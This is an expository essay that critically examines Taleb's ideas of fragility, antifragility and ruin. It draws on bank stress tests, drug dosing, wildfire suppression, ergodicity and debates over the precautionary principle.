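Bank 3's middling result in the ordinary stress test did not reveal that its response was the most lopsided in the sample. It lost a further 4.01 points in a slightly deeper slump but gained only 2.28 in a slightly milder one. The effect was much stronger when several things went wrong together. Bank 2 lost a further 33.65 points of capital when credit growth, credit losses and income all worsened, but gained only 9 when all three improved by the same amount. A few results were slightly antifragile, partly because a bank that shrinks in a slump has fewer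 assets to support.

Bank 6 shows why the gap should not be used alone. It lost 15 points of capital in the slump, the second-worst result, yet it ranks as one of the less fragile banks because its response is almost a straight line. Taleb and colleagues sensibly present the gap as an addition to the ordinary stress test.

They also simulated public debt in seven countries and found that all seven were fragile to slow growth. In the worst case, a large further fall in growth added 80.1 percent of GDP to the debt, while an equal improvement removed 63.1 percent, so the two shocks raised debt by an average of 8.5 percent of GDP. Some of this asymmetry is arithmetic, because debt is measured as a ratio to GDP. The ratio rises faster and faster as GDP shrinks, and the effect builds up over five years.

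The bank simulation also had some curvature built in, because Taleb and colleagues assumed, citing evidence from real banks, that a bank's borrowing costs rise at an increasing rate as its capital falls. The gaps therefore describe how the models behave, and they are a good guide to the real banks only to the extent that the assumptions are accurate. The study did not check whether the banks with the largest gaps later got into more trouble.

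### Where the test fails

The test covers only the range the tester chooses. A bridge might sag by one centimetre for every 10 tonnes and collapse at 45 tonnes. Under loads of 20, 30 and 40 tonnes, it sags by 2, 3 and 4 centimetres. The average of the outer two values equals the middle one, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the bridge counts as robust, although another 5 tonnes would make it collapse.

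The usual remedy is to probe more widely. Taleb and Douady recommend pushing the input progressively further into the tail, and Taleb and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure around other scenarios. They concede that there is no obvious stopping point and that a tester should never pretend to know the full curve. Wider probes are very easy to run on a computer, but finding the real bridge's threshold this way would destroy the bridge.

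Taleb and Douady also admit that the test cannot detect a missing variable, such as when a model for pricing options leaves out the risk that the other party will fail to pay. They play this down, arguing that models usually contain too many variables rather than too few. That may be true in finance, where people can fit elaborate models to plenty of data, but it is much less convincing in ecology. For example, a planner who applied the test to a model of a kelp forest would not learn that the model had left out sea otters.

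The test tolerates some errors in the model. Taleb compares it to a faulty tape measure, which gives a child's height wrongly but can still show that the child is growing. Taleb and West write that acceleration "washes out" errors of up to a factor of ten. This is true if the model is wrong by the same factor everywhere, because the factor cancels out of the ratio, but not if the error changes along the curve. For example, a model of the bridge that left out the collapse would be accurate up to 45 tonnes and useless above that. Taleb and colleagues therefore require, among other conditions, that the model always err in the same direction.

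All these limits apply to natural systems, where choosing what to measure is also a problem. Taleb wrote in the 2018 paper on medicine that the analysis cannot apply unless the response can be expressed as a quantity. For a lake, that might be the amount of algae at different levels of fertiliser, and ecologists can compare many lakes. There is no second copy of a sea or the climate to test, and raising the stress on the real one may cause the harm the test is meant to detect. Researchers can use a computer model instead, but the test then measures the curvature of the model rather than that of the real system. Taleb and Douady list disturbances of natural systems among the uses of their method but do not work through an example.

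Taleb tries to reason without the missing curve when he discusses pollution. He argues that if a little fossil fuel pollution does no harm and a lot can disturb the climate, the harm must accelerate. This shows that the curve bends somewhere between a little and a lot, but not where, or whether it bends only once. As Taleb notes in the 2018 paper, harm levels off when something is completely broken. Once a fishery has collapsed, extra boats do little damage, and a test at that point would find no acceleration.

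### Does it beat other measures of risk?

The main alternative measure is *Value-at-Risk*, the loss a bank expects to exceed only with some small probability, such as 5 percent. Value-at-Risk at the 5 percent level shows no loss for the bet that gains $1 in most years and loses $200 in one year out of a hundred, because the bad year is too rare to count. Taleb and colleagues point out that this gives traders a reason to choose bets whose large losses have a 4 percent probability.

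Regulators have accepted much of this criticism. *On the asymptotic shape of quantile surfaces* (2026) reports that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has replaced Value-at-Risk with *expected shortfall* as its measure of market risk. The change is due to take effect in the European Union in January 2027, although European insurers still use Value-at-Risk.

Expected shortfall is the average result in the worst cases, for example the worst 5 percent. Kondor (2014), in *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall*, judges that it captures dangerous tail movements much better than Value-at-Risk and is harder to manipulate. In the $200 bet, one in five of the worst years brings the large loss and the rest bring the usual $1 gain, so the expected shortfall is $39.20. However, an analyst must know about the 1-in-100 chance to calculate this, and one who relied on a 30-year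 record without the large loss would find no loss.

The three-point test has the advantage of not requiring this probability, but it does require a response curve and can miss the same loss. If the $200 loss occurs only when the market falls by more than 20 percent, a test at falls of 5, 10 and 15 percent will not detect it.

In the first version of their paper (2012), Taleb and Douady claimed that their three-point test "outperforms all other commonly used measures of risk", including expected shortfall and stress tests, but they gave no comparison to support this. They mentioned that the bank Dexia fell into distress shortly after passing a stress test. This shows that a stress test failed, but because they did not apply their own method to Dexia's accounts, it does not show that the three-point test would have succeeded. In the abstract of the published version (2013), they made the milder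 claim that their method "improves on stress testing".

The three-point test could have been properly compared with other measures. Seminar slides from the IMF (2013) present it next to a study that assessed 11 other warning indicators against a measure of actual stress in the financial system. Elie Canetti co-wrote both that study and the one on the three-point test. Without a similar assessment, the test has not been shown to be better than other measures, and it is best treated as an easy and useful extra check on a stress test.

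### Mathematics and evidence

In *Creative Resilience*, a review of *Antifragile* for *Nature*, the science writer Michael Shermer (2012) raised a broader complaint about evidence. He suspected Taleb of hindsight and confirmation bias, especially in the claim that large things are fragile. Shermer wrote that mammoths and failed companies are easy to list, but that boa constrictors and many large mammals were surviving, and Apple and Google were flourishing. He added that the book gave companies and countries no checklist for preparing for black swans, and that much of life follows slow, predictable trends.

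In *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea*, Taleb replied that Shermer had misunderstood the concept. He defined fragility as accelerating sensitivity to a harmful stressor, which one can measure without knowing an item's history or forecasting rare events. He described the link between curvature and harm from disorder as a mathematical result, "not derived from empirical data". On the checklist, he said the book contained about 50 rules of thumb.

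The reply is correct about the theorem but doesn't answer the complaint about size. The theorem shows that volatility will hurt large companies if their response to stress is concave. Whether it is concave is an empirical question that a few well-chosen failures can't settle. Taleb drew this distinction in his 2018 paper on medicine, where he wrote that he was not asserting that intermittent fasting is beneficial or that the body's response to food is convex, only that each implies the other.

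The evidence on size is better for construction projects. In *Antifragile*, Taleb cites research on large projects by Bent Flyvbjerg, who found that cost overruns on bridges and tunnels, as a percentage of the budget, grow markedly with project size. Roads show no serious effect of this kind, which Taleb attributes to the fact that builders complete them in short segments and can correct small errors as they go.

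## Antifragility and the cost of suppressing variation

Antifragility requires protection from extreme losses, so it is more than the reverse of fragility. Taleb and Douady therefore distinguish two kinds of fragile exposure but only one kind of antifragile exposure.

| Large losses possible? | Large gains possible? | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Fragile | Selling an uncapped option |
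| Yes | Yes | Fragile | Buying shares with a lot of borrowed money |
| No | No | Robust | Keeping cash in an insured account |
| No | Yes | Antifragile | Owning an option |

Bigger price swings might raise the borrower's average result, because a few enormous gains can outweigh many bankruptcies. The borrower would then be antifragile by the definition in Taleb's 2011 essay, which applied the term to anything that benefits from variability on average. The later condition about losses excludes the borrower.

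### Ways of gaining from variation

Trial and error benefits from variation when failures do little harm and people can keep the successes. Suppose a cook tries 20 versions of a soup and keeps the best. If their quality follows a bell curve, the best will typically be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, so doubling the spread doubles the cook's gain. The bad soups waste only their ingredients. But someone who tests 20 unknown mushrooms by eating them could be poisoned by a single one, so more variety makes that experiment more dangerous.

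Taleb's *barbell* strategy deliberately creates this protection by combining great safety with great risk and avoiding the middle. Equihua, Espinosa Aldama and colleagues (2020), in *Ecosystem antifragility*, give his usual example of an investor who puts 90 percent of their money in very safe assets and 10 percent in very risky ones. If the safe assets really are safe, the investor can lose only a tenth, while someone who puts everything into medium-risk assets can lose it all if the risk estimate is wrong. The barbell limits the loss but doesn't guarantee a gain. An investor who refills the risky tenth every year and always loses it has less than half the money left after seven years.

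A population can gain from shocks that kill its members. If ten of a million bacteria resist an antibiotic, the drug may kill all the others, but after 17 doublings the ten survivors will have more than a million descendants that the drug can't kill. This works only if the members differ, the survivors pass on what saved them, and enough of them survive. A disinfectant that kills all million leaves none to reproduce. Even a shock that the population gains from reduces its variation, which leaves less for the next shock to select from.

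Bacterial resistance benefits the bacterial population, but individual bacteria die and the patient is harmed. In a summary of *Antifragile* on his website, Fooled by Randomness, Taleb lists bacterial resistance among his examples and separately condemns people who become antifragile by making others fragile. An antifragile system is therefore not necessarily good, because that also depends on who gains.

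### Steady and alternating doses

*Hormesis* is a response in which a small dose is beneficial but a large dose is harmful. People often use it to illustrate antifragility, but varying the dose isn't always better than keeping it steady. Suppose a daily dose of 5 brings 10 units of benefit, while doses of 0 and 10 bring none. A steady 5 is then much better than alternating between 0 and 10, because the response is concave around its peak.

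Variation helps where the curve is convex. Taleb and West point out that many medical responses are S-shaped. The effect starts near zero, rises faster and faster, and then levels off as it approaches a ceiling. Pharmacologists often describe such a response with the Hill function,

H(x) = 100 / (1 + (C/x)ⁿ),

where x is the dose, C is the dose that gives half the maximum effect, n sets the steepness, and H is the effect as a percentage of the maximum. When n is above 1, the curve changes from convex to concave at

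x* = C((n − 1)/(n + 1))^(1/n).

With C = 10 and n = 4, the change comes at a dose of about 8.8. The table shows the average effect of a steady dose and of three alternating schedules with the same mean.

| Mean dose | Steady | 120%, then 80% | 140%, then 60% | 200%, then nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.5 | 13.1 | 17.4 | 33.7 |
| 12 | 67.5 | 63.5 | 55.0 | 48.5 |

More variation in the drug's dose improves the result when the mean dose is 6, and the most uneven schedule nearly triples the effect. When the mean dose is 12, the result gets worse as the schedule moves further from a steady dose.

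For a cancer drug, the relevant effect is the change in the tumour's growth rate. Suppose an untreated tumour grows by 2 percent a day, and the drug can lower that rate by at most 10 percentage points. With a daily dose of 6 units, the tumour would be about two-thirds larger after 60 days. With 12 units every other day, the same total amount, it would shrink to less than half its original size. Taleb and West warn that researchers often report only the share of cells that survive to the end of an experiment, which hides the curvature in how the growth rate responds to dose.

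The patient's body has a response curve too. If side effects rise faster and faster with the dose, alternating doses makes them worse, unless the days off give the body time to recover. A doctor has to compare both curves before choosing an uneven schedule.

The most direct evidence Taleb and West cite is an experiment in living organisms, in which weekly doses of a drug that blocks a growth signal reduced tumours more than daily doses adding up to the same total. They also discuss *adaptive therapy*, in which doctors adjust treatment as the tumour responds. West, Kim and colleagues explain in *A survey of open questions in adaptive therapy* that it deliberately keeps many treatable cells alive so that they compete with resistant ones. The first trial of adaptive therapy was a small pilot in prostate cancer. Taleb and West concede that the therapy lowers the total dose and doesn't explicitly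 aim for more variation, so any success would not show that variation itself had helped.

Resistant cells also complicate the calculation. A dose may be on the concave part of the curve for sensitive cells and on the convex part for resistant ones, and in a mixed tumour the better schedule can switch between steady and uneven several times as the dose rises. In *A concept of antifragility for dynamical systems*, Sontag (2024) showed that a tumour whose cell types can turn into one another eventually settles, under any constant dose, into a fixed mix of cells that grows at a single rate. Splitting the time between a high and a low dose slows the tumour more than a steady dose with the same total if the graph of this rate against the dose is concave, and less if it is convex. Sontag's proof gives each dose enough time for the mix of cells to settle, so it does not directly cover doses that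 alternate daily.

### Networks and ecosystems

Pineda, Kim and Gershenson (2018), in *A Novel Antifragility Measure Based on Satisfaction*, looked for antifragility in Boolean networks, which are simplified models of how genes switch one another on and off. Each node is either on or off, and a fixed rule sets its next state from the current states of its input nodes. For each number of inputs per node from one to five, they built 50 random networks of 100 nodes and ran each network for 200 steps from ten starting states, with and without random flips of some nodes.

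Networks with one or two inputs per node scored higher after moderate disturbance. With flips at every step, the two-input networks gained until about 20 nodes were flipping at a time and lost beyond that. Networks with three or more inputs never gained. Pineda and colleagues then tested seven published models of biological systems, with 12 to 32 nodes each. With flips at every step, four gained over some range, including models of immune cells and the gut microbiome, while a model of the plant cell cycle lost. With less frequent flips, all seven gained in some settings.

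These gains depend on an odd score. Pineda and colleagues measured success as complexity, defined as

C = 4E(1 − E),

where E is 0 if the nodes never change and 1 if they are on exactly half the time. The score is highest halfway between these extremes, when each node spends about 89 percent of its time in one state. Now imagine a board of 100 unconnected lights that always switch themselves off. Left alone, it scores 0. If someone turns on 11 lights at random at every step, each light is on about 11 percent of the time and the board scores almost 1. It would rank as highly antifragile, although it does nothing useful before or after. The experiment shows that noise can make a frozen network more varied, which is much less than showing that a cell works better under stress.

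Pineda and colleagues acknowledge that they chose complexity as the score arbitrarily and that performance or fitness could replace it. Two follow-up studies, *A Multilayer Structure Facilitates the Production of Antifragile Systems* (2019) and *Temporal, structural, and functional heterogeneities extend criticality and antifragility* (2022), still used complexity.

Equihua and colleagues propose using the same measure for ecosystems. They suggest, but don't test, that a healthy ecosystem may follow something like a barbell strategy, with a balance of strong and weak links between species. Their one example with data is a ponderosa pine forest in Oregon that burned severely in the Eyerly fire of 2002. They used monthly satellite readings of greenness to calculate Fisher information, a statistic that is high when readings vary little. Fisher information returned to its earlier level after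 about 18 months, but greenness did not. The example tests a possible measure of recovery and shows no sign that the forest gained from the fire.

More recent proposals for software use the term "antifragility" differently. *RESMETRIC* (2025) defines it as resilience that improves from one disruption to the next, and *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) tests whether systems of language models respond to stress in a way that is compatible with later improvement. This kind of learning changes the response curve over time, whereas Taleb's convexity describes the curve's shape at a given time, so a system can have either property without the other.

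### Do suppressed small fires become large ones?

On his website, Taleb argues that if natural systems that have survived are antifragile, depriving them of volatility and stress will weaken or even kill them. The premise is too broad, because survival shows only that past shocks were not fatal. Taleb and Douady take a house's survival through many small tremors as evidence that it is fragile, so survival alone can't show that a forest is antifragile.

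Ecologists had made a more careful version of the argument before Taleb. Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, criticised managers who try to make nature predictable. They say such managers assume that a problem has clear limits and that effects are roughly proportional to causes. Control may succeed at first, but it reduces natural variation, which leaves the system less able to cope with outside shocks. Their "Golden Rule" is that managers should keep "critical types and ranges of natural variation". The rule doesn't treat all variation as useful, but managers must work out which kinds are critical. *The Pathology of Command and Control* adds that researchers have stated the theory inconsistently and informally, which makes it hard to test.

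Forest fires are the standard example. When crews put out a fire, the wood and brush it would have burned stay in the forest and can feed a later one. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, call this the suppression paradox. They distinguish it from an immediate effect, the *suppression bias*, which arises because crews can put out mild fires much more easily than severe ones.

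The bias occurs even without a build-up of fuel. Suppose 90 mild fires would each burn 10 hectares and 10 severe fires would each burn 100. If crews put out all the mild fires immediately, the burned area falls from 1,900 to 1,000 hectares, but severe fires now account for all of it instead of about half. The remaining fires are more severe on average, although no individual fire has become worse.

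Kreider and colleagues measured this effect by simulating fires with identical weather, fuel and starting points, changing only how crews responded. They ran 5 million fires at varying levels of dryness and another 5 million at varying fuel levels. Compared with no suppression, maximum suppression more than doubled the share of each fire that burned at high severity. It also raised average severity by as much as 102 years of drying would under a high-emissions climate scenario. The largest 1 percent of fires accounted for 91 percent of the burned area, compared with 4 percent without suppression. The 91 percent figure is close to the record in the United States, where 1 percent of fires account for 98 percent of the burned area.

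In the simulation, earlier fires have no effect on later ones, so these results don't show that putting out small fires leads to large ones later. Kreider and colleagues set the amount of fuel themselves, raising it at a rate taken from other models of the western United States. As fuel increased, the burned area doubled every 19 years under maximum suppression and every 94 years with no suppression. Suppression still reduced the total area burned, so the faster growth started from a much lower base. Kreider and colleagues think they may have underestimated the harm from suppression, because a real forest where crews put out every fire would also accumulate fuel faster.

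Strong suppression can work for a time. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* reports that, in simulations of a Mediterranean landscape, active firefighting cut the burned area by up to about 89 percent, with little difference between climate scenarios. A weaker, opportunistic strategy cut it by only about 10 percent.

Suppressing small shocks leads to larger ones later only if something dangerous builds up between shocks, the small shocks would have removed it, and people can't remove it another way. A forest where fuel accumulates can meet all three conditions. Putting out a small stove fire in a kitchen doesn't meet them, because it doesn't make the next fire larger. Anyone who applies the argument elsewhere should be able to say what is accumulating.

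Kreider and colleagues also simulated a policy that lets mild fires spread and concentrates on suppressing more intense ones. The share of each fire that burned at high severity was about 17 percent lower than with no suppression, averaged over the range of dryness. They accept that this policy may be unsafe or impractical near buildings, and that it would probably cause light smoke more often. Crews can also burn off fuel in mild weather, which keeps the useful part of the variation at a time and place they choose.

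### Is antifragility a new idea?

Kovalenko and Sornette (2012), in *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*, argue that antifragility does not exist as a general property. They accept that bones and muscles need stress, and note that astronauts lose both in weightlessness. But bodies evolved under gravity, so they consider it almost a tautology that a body works badly without it. In their view, a system benefits from a stress only because it developed together with that stress.

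It is useful to restrict antifragility to stressors that an organism co-evolved with, because bones that grow stronger under heavy loads gain nothing from lead in drinking water. Taleb and West come close to agreeing when they suggest using the body's response to fasting to estimate how irregular our ancestors' food supply was. However, co-evolution doesn't explain every case. The owner of an option gains from volatility because of a contract.

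Kovalenko and Sornette also object that options protect their holders only if someone else is able to pay. By October 1987, more than a third of US institutional investors were using "portfolio insurance", which imitated a put option by selling shares as prices fell. When many of them sold at once, they pushed prices down further. In 2008, banks that had insured their mortgage investments with the insurance company AIG discovered that it couldn't cover the losses, and public money paid for most of the rescue. The AIG case is stronger evidence because the banks held real contracts and still needed a bailout, whereas the investors of 1987 owned no actual option.

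Kovalenko and Sornette conclude that a strategy which gains from some shocks is always vulnerable to others. Taleb had already written in his 2011 essay that a thing can be fragile to some events and not others, and that organisms gain from stress only "up to a point". The criticism therefore does not undermine his formal definition, but it does undermine his broader statements, such as the claim that everything bottom-up thrives under the right amount of stress, because they do not specify the kind or amount of stress.

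The risk researcher Terje Aven was more favourable. In *The Concept of Antifragility and its Implications* (Aven, 2015), he found that Taleb's idea adds something important to risk analysis by drawing attention to how performance changes over time. Some variation and risk now may be necessary for better performance later, and an analyst who tries only to reduce current risk would overlook this.

Critics can also say that ecologists already had the word "resilience". Taleb and West reply that the word is vague, since people use it both for resisting stress and for gaining from it. Equihua and colleagues support this by citing a count of at least 163 definitions of stability and resilience. But some resilience researchers did allow for gains mathematically. Kovalenko and Sornette describe recovery by Λ, the ratio of a system's final level to its level before the shock, and Λ can be greater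 than 1.

If a forest ends up 10 percent more productive after a fire, Λ is 1.1, but this doesn't show whether the forest would do better with one large fire or with several small ones that burn the same total area. The convexity of the forest's response does show this, if someone has measured that response.

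## Why a risk of total loss is treated differently

Taleb uses the word *ruin* for losses that allow no recovery, such as the extinction of a species or the bankruptcy of a gambler who cannot borrow. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that people should not weigh a risk of ruin against benefits as they weigh other risks. They reason that ruin becomes nearly certain when people keep taking even small risks of it, and that the harm is irreversible and effectively infinite.

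### Small risks that add up

If an action has a chance p of causing ruin each time, the chance of surviving it n times is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of ruin is therefore

P(ruin) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Taleb and colleagues use a risk of 1 in 10,000 as their example.

| Number of exposures | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 6,931 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

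They add that anyone who finds such a risk reasonable once will find the next one reasonable too. They conclude that society must treat "any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable".

Different risks add up in the same way. Taleb lists riding a motorcycle, smoking, flying one's own propeller plane and joining the mafia. If each carried a 1 percent chance of death a year, a person who did all four would have about a 30 percent chance of surviving 30 years. Taleb thinks behavioural researchers miss this when they ask people about one risk at a time and conclude that people worry too much about small risks.

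The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't make ruin inevitable for someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 risk only once. Their chance of ruin is still 1 in 10,000. A society could take a hundred such risks and then stop, with a total chance of about 1 percent. But somebody has to keep count, which is difficult in practice. If a hundred companies each propose one small risk, each can truthfully call its own contribution negligible, and so can the next hundred, while the total risk keeps growing.

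Taleb later advised asking how much a repeated exposure shortens life expectancy, which clearly distinguishes repeated risks from those taken once. Suppose natural disasters give humanity a 1 in a million chance of extinction each year, so that it can expect to last a million years. A technology that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance every year cuts this to about 9,900 years. If people run that added risk only once, the average loss is 100 years.

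### When the risk falls

The formula also assumes that the risk stays the same. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C.P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", according to the Taipei Times (2022). Even a constant risk of 10 percent a year would have left a 35 percent chance of getting through that decade. The risk can also fall. In *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2022) quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1 percent this year and people cut it by a fifth each year, the chance that nuclear war ever happens is only about 5 percent. At a constant 1 percent a year, the chance would reach 50 percent after 69 years.

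If p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are the risks in successive periods, the chance of surviving forever is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

As long as ruin isn't certain in any one period, this product is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. A risk that starts at 1 in 200 and halves every period has a sum of 1 in 100, which leaves a 99 percent chance of surviving forever. A risk of 1 in 200, then 1 in 201, then 1 in 202, and so on, also keeps falling, but so slowly that the sum grows without limit. The chance of survival drops to 50 percent after 199 periods and continues towards zero.

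*Survival Strategies* (2008) applies this reasoning to data stored on hard drives. Suppose each drive has a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, and the owner begins the first year with one working copy, the second with two, and so on. The risk of losing every copy is then 10 percent in the first year, 1 percent in the second, and ten times smaller each year after that, which gives the data an 89 percent chance of lasting forever. The calculation works only if the drives fail independently, and ten copies in one building may all burn in the same fire.

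We can't copy the Earth, but its regions can be more or less independent of one another. Taleb and colleagues recommend barriers that stop shocks from spreading, which is the same remedy on a larger scale. The repetition argument is therefore a strong reason not to keep adding risks of ruin at a constant rate, but it doesn't show that a society will ruin itself if it gets safer fast enough.

### One gambler over time

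In mathematics, an *absorbing state* is one that a process can enter but never leave. Having no money is an absorbing state for a gambler who can't borrow. Taleb imagines a hundred people who each gamble in a casino. If the 28th goes bust, the 29th can still play, so the casino can work out its profit by averaging over all of them. But if one person gambles every day and goes bust on day 28, that person can't play on day 29 or any later day.

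Suppose a gambler starts with $100 and repeatedly stakes everything on a bet that doubles the money nine times out of ten and otherwise loses it all. Each round raises average wealth by 80 percent. After ten rounds, the average over many such gamblers is about $35,700, but 65 percent of them have nothing and the others have $102,400 each. After 50 rounds, the average is about $580 trillion, but only about 1 gambler in 194 has any money left. The average is what each gambler would receive if a large crowd pooled its winnings, but a person who keeps gambling alone will almost certainly end up with nothing.

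The physicist Ole Peters bases a general criticism of economics on gaps like this one. A quantity is *ergodic* if its average over many parallel cases equals its average in a single case over a long time. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), Peters and Gell-Mann argue that an average over possible outcomes is meaningful to a decision-maker only if many cases exist side by side or the quantity is ergodic. They propose judging a gamble by how fast it makes wealth grow over time. Taleb credits them with a revolution in decision theory.

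The standard example comes from *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018). A gambler repeatedly tosses a fair coin, gaining 50 percent of their wealth on heads and losing 40 percent on tails. Average wealth rises by 5 percent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5 percent a round. If everyone in a crowd starts with $100, their average wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150, but a gambler with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents, and only about 14 percent of the crowd are ahead.

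Nobody in this example is ruined in the strict sense, because wealth shrinks but never reaches zero, and a lucky run could restore it. The problem is the size of the stake. If the gambler risks only a quarter of their wealth on each toss, one head and one tail together multiply it by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, and the typical $100 grows to about $186 after 100 rounds. The *Kelly criterion*, a rule from the 1950s for maximising long-run growth, prescribes this stake. It supports taking the risk in small pieces, whereas Taleb and colleagues want people to avoid a risk of ruin altogether.

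### What economists make of ergodicity

Economists usually assume that people maximise average *utility*, a measure of how much their wealth is worth to them, rather than average wealth. An extra dollar is usually worth less to someone who already has many. In *The Peters Paradox*, the economist Roger Farmer points out that people with the most commonly used utility function, the logarithm of wealth, would refuse Peters's bet. Their average change in utility would be ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.05 a round.

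Peters and Adamou agree that the two approaches give the same answer here. They prove that this happens whenever the utility function matches the way wealth changes, so it must be logarithmic if gains and losses multiply and linear if they add. But economists attribute people's caution partly to taste, while Peters and Adamou attribute it to circumstances and predict that the same person will behave differently when they change.

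Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reject the charge that standard theory rests on an unstated assumption of ergodicity. They argue that a person can sensibly average over outcomes that will never all happen, because every decision under uncertainty involves imagining such outcomes. They also criticise an experiment that Peters cited to support his prediction. Participants made 312 choices with multiplicative outcomes and 312 with additive ones, but payment in each case depended on only ten randomly drawn choices. Multiplicative outcomes are harder to work out, and Doctor and colleagues think this difficulty could itself have made participants more cautious.

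Their counterexample to growth as a goal starts with $10,000 and lasts three rounds. Under plan A, wealth shrinks to a thousandth in every round, so the owner is certain to end with less than a cent. Under plan B, each round multiplies wealth by 10 with a probability of 99.99 percent and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power of 200,000. The owner then ends with $10 million with a probability of more than 99.9 percent. Yet plan A has the higher average growth rate, because the tiny chance of an enormous loss pulls plan B's average below plan A's.

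Peters could answer that three rounds are too few. He warned in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) that averages over time mean nothing without a sequence of equivalent rounds. That answer also limits how Taleb can use Peters's work, since a society that decides once whether to release a particular organism has no such sequence either. Taleb would have to show that the decision belongs to a series of similar ones, so his argument would again depend on repetition.

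The doubling bet uses only ordinary probability, not ergodicity, to show that an absorbing state matters. Logarithmic utility has a much stronger implication, which is that people who judge bets by it will refuse any chance of losing everything, however small the chance and however large the prize, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

### Can the cost be infinite?

Taleb and colleagues also reject cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies gains and losses by their probabilities, in cases of possible ruin. They measure harm as the total destruction over all the time it lasts. If it lasts forever, the total is infinite, and an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. They take gains to be necessarily finite, so no gain can balance such a harm.

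They also argue that destroying everything is much more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because it also takes away the future. This is persuasive, but it supports treating the loss as very large, not infinite. A permanent loss is infinite only if the thing lost would otherwise have lasted forever. If humanity can expect to last another million years, its extinction would take away those million years, which is a finite loss.

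Gains can be permanent too. The eradication of smallpox spares people the disease every year, and if the benefits are added up over all future time, they are infinite, just as the harms of ruin are. A reader on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog similarly objected that the benefits of modified crops might be infinite or at least very large. Another reader replied to the paper that if each person's lifetime welfare has a limit, ruin stops further welfare from accumulating but doesn't produce an infinite loss.

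Treating a loss as infinite also makes some easy decisions impossible. Suppose an asteroid has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, and an attempt to deflect it would remove that danger but has a 1 in a million chance of causing the same disaster by mistake. Humanity should obviously try. But 10 percent of infinity and a millionth of infinity are both infinite, so the calculation cannot rank the two options.

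Taleb and colleagues make this problem worse by adding that even a probability expected to be zero produces infinite harm if there is any uncertainty about it. Nobody is perfectly certain about anything, so every action would carry infinite expected harm, and so would every failure to act. They avoid this conclusion by treating some risks as practically zero. For example, they say people need not fear that scratching their nose will set off a chain of events that ends life on Earth, because the planet has survived trillions of small disturbances. This is sensible, but it means they too ignore some very small probabilities, which they could not do if the harm were truly infinite.

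### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a person should believe in God even if the chance that God exists is small, because belief means giving up only something finite, such as some pleasures, but brings infinite happiness if God exists. The usual objection is that another god might exist who punishes exactly that belief. Believing then carries a possible infinite loss as well as a possible infinite gain, so the argument no longer gives a reason to choose belief over disbelief, or the reverse.

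Gelman's readers compared the precautionary argument to Pascal's wager and raised the same objection. One imagined that modified crops might start a chain of events that killed off bees over a decade. Another answered that the crops might equally save bees from an extinction already on its way. If neither story has any evidence behind it, treating the loss of the bees as infinitely bad gives no reason to prefer one choice over the other.

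Gelman was generally sympathetic to Taleb. He agreed that risks that strike everyone at once, such as an asteroid impact or a global war, need different treatment from car crashes. But he was wary of arguments about "the burden of proof" and "scientific near-certainty", because they resemble what he calls the fallacy of the one-sided bet, which includes Pascal's wager.

When people ask whether everyone must act as if imaginary dangers such as the Loch Ness monster existed, Taleb and colleagues reply that the monster could harm only visitors to Loch Ness. That answer works for the monster, but it relies on the harm being limited, not on the lack of evidence. It wouldn't answer the people who feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, and who went to court to stop it. That harm would have been global and permanent,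 so the only good reply was that physicists had strong grounds to think it wouldn't happen.

### Risks on every side

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strict precaution defeats itself because precautions carry risks too. A ban on a pesticide might cause crop losses, and a ban on a power source might lead people to burn something dirtier. If people must avoid every action that might do serious harm, they must also avoid these bans. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they tend to focus on one danger at a time.

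Taleb and colleagues answer that Sunstein fails to separate local harm from global ruin. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but the accident doesn't kill other pedestrians, and some may learn from it. Ordinary risk management is enough for such cases. This excludes most of Sunstein's examples, since few bans could end civilisation. How often the conflict recurs depends on which risks count as ruinous, which is a separate question.

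Avoiding one global risk can leave society exposed to another. In the blog post *Criticising Taleb’s Precautionary Principle Paper*, Alan Forrester draws on the physicist David Deutsch to argue that existing knowledge may also contain errors that could destroy civilisation, and that a society that stops innovating keeps those errors and loses the means to correct them. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) reaches a similar result with an economic model. If some risky technology already exists, stopping development isn't safe, and faster development can lower the total risk by bringing solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. In the model, the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero.

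Taleb and colleagues accept that both sides can carry a risk of ruin, since they warn that an action meant to prevent one disaster may create another. They advise removing whatever causes the threat rather than adding a new remedy. This is often wise, but it does not help against an asteroid, and removal can also be dangerous. The Taipei Times asks, for example, whether the United States could still deter Russian aggression in Europe if it destroyed its nuclear weapons.

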